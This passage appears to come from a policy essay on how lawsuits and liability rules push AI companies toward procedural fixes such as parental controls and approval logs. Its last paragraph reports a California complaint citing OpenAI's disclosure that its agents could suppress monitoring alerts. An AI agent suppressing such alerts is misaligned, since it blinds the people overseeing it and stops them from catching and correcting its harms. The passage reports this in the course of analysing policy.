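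Lawsuits over chatbots offer some indirect evidence. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. Character Technologies, which was facing several suits, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations on Character.AI that November. Legislators and the press were also putting pressure on both companies. The changes restricted who could use the products and how, and neither required a new training reward.

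After an expensive judgment, companies will probably change their procedures and contracts before they retrain a model. A deployer can add an approval step within days, and a developer can tighten its contracts, while retraining takes longer and may make the model less useful. Under a negligence rule, a company may also prefer precautions that look good in court, such as a log of human approvals, even when the approver has no time to read what they are approving. Strict liability, which makes the company pay for harm regardless of what its paperwork shows, gives it more reason to find out which precautions work.

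Liability can also discourage openness. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and on a research report in which the company found more capable models harder to supervise. Unless the law also requires developers to report incidents, other companies may respond by publishing less, which would make it even harder for people harmed by their agents to trace the cause.
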